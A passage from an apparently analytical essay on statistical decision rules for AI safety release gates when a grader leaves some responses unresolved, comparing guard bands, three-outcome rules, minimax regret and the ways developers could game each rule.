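The comparison with metrology is inexact, partly because the metrology calculation needs a probability distribution for the error, which the verdicts don't provide for unresolved responses. OIML also assumes that the laboratory has already corrected every important known systematic effect. An evaluator who reports the resolved-only rate has not made such a correction if the grader tends to refuse to grade harmful text. Measurement error can go in either direction, but missing verdicts can only raise the failure rate above the share of all responses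 graded as failures.

Guard bands can also favour the party being tested. OIML gives the example of a speed limit of 100 km/h and a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or more. OIML calls this "guarded rejection" and notes that people often use it when they want clear evidence of a breach before taking a negative action. A developer could argue for the same treatment, with release allowed unless the test proves a failure rate above 5%. The invented model would then be released, since the test has established a failure rate of only 2.0%. The choice of guard band therefore decides who carries the burden of proof, and OIML leaves that choice to business or policy. Guarded rejection has an obvious defect when verdicts are missing, though, because every model would be cleared if the grader labelled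 nothing.

OIML deals only with accept-or-reject decisions. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the United Kingdom's accreditation body for laboratories, includes a rule with a third outcome. For a specified maximum pressure of 120 kPa, an item passes if it measures 120 kPa or less and fails if it measures more than 130 kPa, provided in both cases that the uncertainty is no more than 2 kPa. Any other item is retested. UKAS calls a decision "worthless" if the rule behind it ignores uncertainty altogether.

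### A rule fixed in advance

İşcan (2026), in *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, applied a three-outcome rule to an AI system and fixed the rule before building the test. A small language model read written requirements for a machine and proposed which sensor to use and whether its signal was positive or negative. A separate program then decided whether to release each proposal. İşcan asked whether more than 5% of released proposals were wrong.

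The claim would be "supported" if the one-sided 95% upper limit on the error rate was at most 5%, "refuted" if the lower limit was above 5%, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Even with no errors, a "supported" result required at least 59 releases. The program released 83 proposals from 144 tasks and none were wrong, so the upper limit was 3.5% and the claim was "supported".

The tasks came from 24 machines, and results from the same machine are likely to resemble each other, so İşcan added a check that evaluators could copy. A result with no errors counted as "supported" only if the releases covered at least two-thirds of the machines and no machine supplied more than 20% of the releases. If errors occurred and all came from one machine, the result became "inconclusive".

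The study also shows that a pass may cover very little. In later runs outside the benchmark, one of 146 releases was wrong. Under the basic rule, that result would still be "supported", with an upper limit of about 3.2%, but the extra check would have made it "inconclusive". İşcan's range allows only for sampling error, because an answer key settled whether each release was right. For a safety test with missing verdicts, the same rule can be applied to the wider limits. In the invented evaluation, these are 1.3% to 13.8%, so the result is inconclusive.

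### Deciding on one figure

Some developers will want a rule that always gives an answer. They could compare the threshold with the top of the range, their main estimate, or the top of a plausible span.

Applying the threshold to the top of the range counts every unresolved item as a failure. This is a good rule when a mistake would be grave and hard to reverse, such as publishing the weights of a model that gives usable weapons instructions. Anyone can check the result from three counts without trusting the developer's opinion of its grader. But the rule would block the hypothetical model because the top of its range is 12.0%, even though the human review suggests a rate of 4.0%.

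There is a reasonable case for comparing the main estimate alone with the threshold. Metrologists call the equivalent rule "simple acceptance" or "shared risk", because both sides accept that decisions near the limit will sometimes be wrong in either direction. Stricter rules block many models that meet the threshold. In a test of 1,000 responses with no missing verdicts, a model with a true failure rate of 4% would pass the 95% upper-limit rule only about 40% of the time. If the estimate comes from a random human review, as the 4.0% does, it is unbiased, and a developer making many low-stakes decisions could reasonably rely on it. The 2.2% estimate is less trustworthy because it rests on an untested assumption. OIML and UKAS also allow simple acceptance only if the measurement uncertainty is controlled, usually by keeping it below an agreed maximum.

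A plausible span lies between these two. If c is the highest failure rate among unresolved responses that the developer takes seriously, then the model passes if

unresolved share ≤ (threshold − graded failures / all responses) / c

With c at 20%, the largest allowed unresolved share is 15%, and the invented model passes at 4.0%. With c at 40%, the largest allowed share is 7.5%, and the result is undecided. The rule is attractive because it ignores cases almost nobody believes, such as all 100 unresolved responses being failures. Its weakness is that c directly determines how many responses the developer can leave unresolved and still pass.

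### Minimax regret

None of these rules accounts for how bad a mistake would be. İşcan's rule, for example, treats a true rate of 5.1% and one of 12% as the same error. Manski objects to conventional statistical tests for the same reason and recommends a criterion called minimax regret.

The regret of an action is the gap between its outcome and the best outcome available to someone who knew the truth. Without needing any probabilities, the decision-maker finds the largest regret each action could have within the range, then chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest.

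Assume that the threshold is the point where the benefits and harms of release balance, and that regret grows in proportion to the distance from it. If the true rate is 12.0%, releasing the model is a mistake of 7 points. If it is 2.0%, withholding the model is a mistake of 3 points. With a for the cost per point of a wrongful release and b for the cost per point of wrongly withholding,

largest regret from releasing = 7a

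largest regret from withholding = 3b

If a and b are equal, the developer should withhold the model, since 3 is less than 7. Release is better only if b is more than 7/3 of a, meaning that each point of wrongful delay is over 2.3 times as bad as each point of wrongful release.

The same reasoning gives a largest unresolved share for release:

unresolved share < (threshold − graded failures / all responses) × (1 + b/a)

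| Cost of wrongly withholding, relative to wrongful release (b/a) | Unresolved share must be below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 6.0% |
| 2.33 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 18.0% |

As the harm of a wrongful release grows relative to that of delay, the allowance approaches the three-outcome rule's 3%. That rule's strict condition for a pass therefore suits someone who thinks a wrongful release is incomparably worse than delay. The condition also matches the maximin criterion, which considers only the worst outcome of each action. If the model is released, its failure rate could be as high as 12.0%, whereas withholding it changes nothing, so maximin means withholding the model whenever any part of the range is above 5%.

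Manski also considers a decision-maker who can give different people different treatments. Minimax regret then favours splitting them. If both kinds of error are weighted equally, the model should be withheld from 7/(7 + 3), or 70%, of people and given to the other 30%. The largest regret is then 2.1 points, whether the model is dangerous (0.3 × 7) or safe (0.7 × 3), compared with 3 points for withholding it from everyone.

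This is an argument for staged release, but Manski's basic setting assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else, which is often untrue for AI. Weapons instructions harm people who never used the model, and a determined attacker may get an account among the first 30%, so limiting early access to vetted users makes more sense than choosing users at random.

Someone also has to decide how to weigh the harm from a bad release against the losses from a delay. A developer loses revenue directly from a delay, while other people bear much of the harm from a bad release. In Manski's scheme, society chooses the values and researchers supply the range of possible facts, but a developer that sets its own weights does both.

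### What each rule encourages

Developers will adapt to a rule that decides whether a product ships, even without meaning to cheat. Suppose a model fails on 60 of 1,000 responses, a true failure rate of 6.0%. With a grader that labelled every response correctly, the model would be blocked. Now suppose a second grader left 40 of the failures and 60 of the harmless responses unresolved. If the evaluators dropped those responses, 20 failures would remain among 900 verdicts, and the model would pass with a rate of 2.2%. A team that tries several graders and keeps the one with the lowest reported failure rate could easily end up with the second.

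Counting unresolved responses as failures removes that advantage, but the same team can now lower its rate by deleting the "not assessable" label from the instructions, or by making the software record the more likely label whenever the grader gives no clear verdict. If the grader then labels 95 of the 100 difficult responses safe, the test shows 25 failures, no unresolved responses and a rate of 2.5%. At least 35 of those 95 responses are failures wrongly labeled safe, and these errors are harder to find than unresolved responses.

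| Rule | How a developer could exploit it |
|---|---|
| Drop unresolved responses | Use a grader that declines hard cases |
| Count them as failures, or use the top of the range | Force the grader to guess |
| Use the main estimate | Choose the assumption after seeing the counts |
| Use a plausible span | Choose an optimistic span |
| Minimax regret | Exaggerate the cost of delay |
| Three outcomes | Force guesses, or repeat the test until it passes |

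If the next step is simply to test again, a model that should fail can eventually pass by luck. Suppose a model's true failure rate is just above the threshold, and it has a 5% chance of passing any one test. Over ten independent tests, its chance of passing at least once is about 40%. The rule should therefore allow a fixed number of further steps and combine the results of all of them.

### Caps, fixed graders and compulsory review

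A developer could set a cap on the share of unresolved items and declare the test invalid if the share exceeds it. This resembles the limits that OIML and UKAS place on measurement uncertainty. In one OIML example, an instrument passes only if the uncertainty is at most a third of the largest permitted error. A cap is easy to understand and gives engineers a target before the test.

But a fixed cap doesn't guarantee that the range is below the threshold. With a cap of 3% and a resolved-only rate of 4.5%, the true rate could be as high as 7.4%. The cap has to shrink as graded failures rise, as in the formula above. A cap also encourages forced guesses, since those bring the unresolved share to zero.

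A grader can return a valid score for every item and still grade poorly. Zeloni and colleagues had two models each judge whether 1,200 answers stuck to their source documents. Neither model returned an unreadable or invalid score, so both would have passed a cap on missing verdicts. But on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-4o scored 0.78 and the cheaper GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.60. Both models are old, and the task wasn't safety grading.

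Fixing the grader's settings before the test deals with part of this. Zeloni and colleagues tie each validation to the exact model, instructions and scoring threshold, and any change of grader voids the validation. They require at least 100 cases, each labelled independently by two people, before a grader's scores can block a release. UKAS takes a similar approach to tests that depend on a person's senses. In its example, an examiner who classifies smells must show 99.5% reliability in a daily proficiency test. For a safety grader, the fixed settings should include the parser, the retry rule and any label it uses to abstain, and the validation cases should include responses on which it gives no verdict.

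A fixed grader can still leave hard cases unresolved. Compulsory human review of a random sample of unresolved responses removes the benefit of doing so, because the reviewers will find the failures that the grader avoided. This review doesn't catch forced guesses unless reviewers also read a random sample of the responses graded as safe. Someone other than the team that wants to ship the model should draw both samples. Of the three remedies, review is the most expensive and the hardest to replace.

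### Do worst-case rules block every release?

Manski reports that William Cochran, one of the statisticians who first proposed worst-case calculations for surveys in 1954, later judged their results too large to be useful. A developer could likewise object that a rule based on the top of the range would stop every release.

A model with 2% graded failures passes, before sampling error, if no more than 3% of responses are unresolved. Real tests can get close to that level. Zhou and colleagues had 2.0% inconclusive runs, and Jain and colleagues reduced unlabelled outputs to 3.5% with simple repairs. Under the three-outcome rule, a developer above the limit can still work towards a pass, starting with 50 human labels in the invented evaluation.

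The complaint is stronger when a developer runs many tests. If a safe model has a 5% chance of an undecided result on each of 40 independent evaluations, it has an 87% chance of at least one. The developer should budget for human review in advance, or whoever decides the result will be under pressure to meet the release date. When the threshold is very low, people may have to read every unresolved response.

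### Release gates and frameworks in use

Most published release rules compare a single figure with a threshold. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release gate for a marketing chatbot, with three possible outcomes: promote, hold and rollback. Promotion requires, among other things, a safety pass rate of at least 95%, the same limit as in the invented evaluation. A result that misses a target but reaches at least 70% of it leads to a hold. The gate has no allowance for uncertainty, so a safety pass rate of 94% leads to a hold and a rate of 97% meets the target regardless of how many scenarios were tested. The largest test set had 133 scenarios. Even if all of them had tested safety, 4 failures would have given a pass rate of 97%, with an upper limit on the failure rate of about 6.8%, which is above the 5% that the target allows.

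Zeloni and colleagues' gate comes closer to a rule for missing evidence, and in one respect it is stricter than the three-outcome rule. It sends the whole run to manual review when there is even one case it can't evaluate, even if that case couldn't change the result. When it compares two versions of a system, it estimates the probability that the new one is worse by more than a set margin. In simulations where the new version really was worse, the gate still promoted it 22% to 35% of the time, compared with 29% to 42% for a simpler gate.

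Industry benchmarks convert a single rate into a grade. Ghosh and colleagues explain that AILuminate divides a system's rate of violating responses by that of a reference system. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", and 3 or more earns "Poor", with "Good" and "Fair" between them. If the reference system's rate were 4.0%, the invented evaluation's range would give ratios from 0.5 to 3.0, so the model could receive any of the four grades depending on the missing verdicts.

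MLCommons's newer jailbreak test has missing verdicts on a larger scale. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that unsafe responses from eight open models rose from 11.1% on plain prompts to 18.7% under attack, a gap of 7.6 points. They ran twelve kinds of attack but excluded one from the figures because of a limitation in the evaluator. Because they disclose the exclusion, readers can calculate its possible effect. If each attack produced equally many responses, the unsafe rate over all twelve could be from 17.1% to 25.4%, and the gap from 6.0 to 14.3 points.

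Among the large developers, xAI has published a limit much like the invented one, as part of the quantitative thresholds in its risk management framework (xAI, 2025). *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the criterion for misuse as an answer rate of "less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries" and complains that xAI didn't say whether it had met this limit. As quoted, the criterion doesn't cover queries on which a grader reached no verdict, and a result of 2.0% to 12.0% wouldn't show whether the rate was below 5%. UKAS says that many published engineering standards also set a limit without a decision rule, and it tells laboratories to agree on one with the customer.

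The company's later framework moves towards a guard band. xAI (2026) applies its criteria for accepting a risk "incorporating a margin of security" and considers how reliable the evaluation methods were, but the framework's account of that decision gives no figure for the margin or for an acceptable failure rate. It lists limited access for trusted parties, a form of staged release, as an option. The framework draws on the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, including some of its terminology.

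Many thresholds in developers' safety policies concern a model's capabilities rather than its failure rate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The first element it lists is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without new protections. Where a company measures that ability with a test score, the three-outcome rule works in the same way, but the cautious convention is to count unresolved answers as correct. Ordinary benchmarks often count them as wrong, which in a test of dangerous abilities makes the model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it may be.
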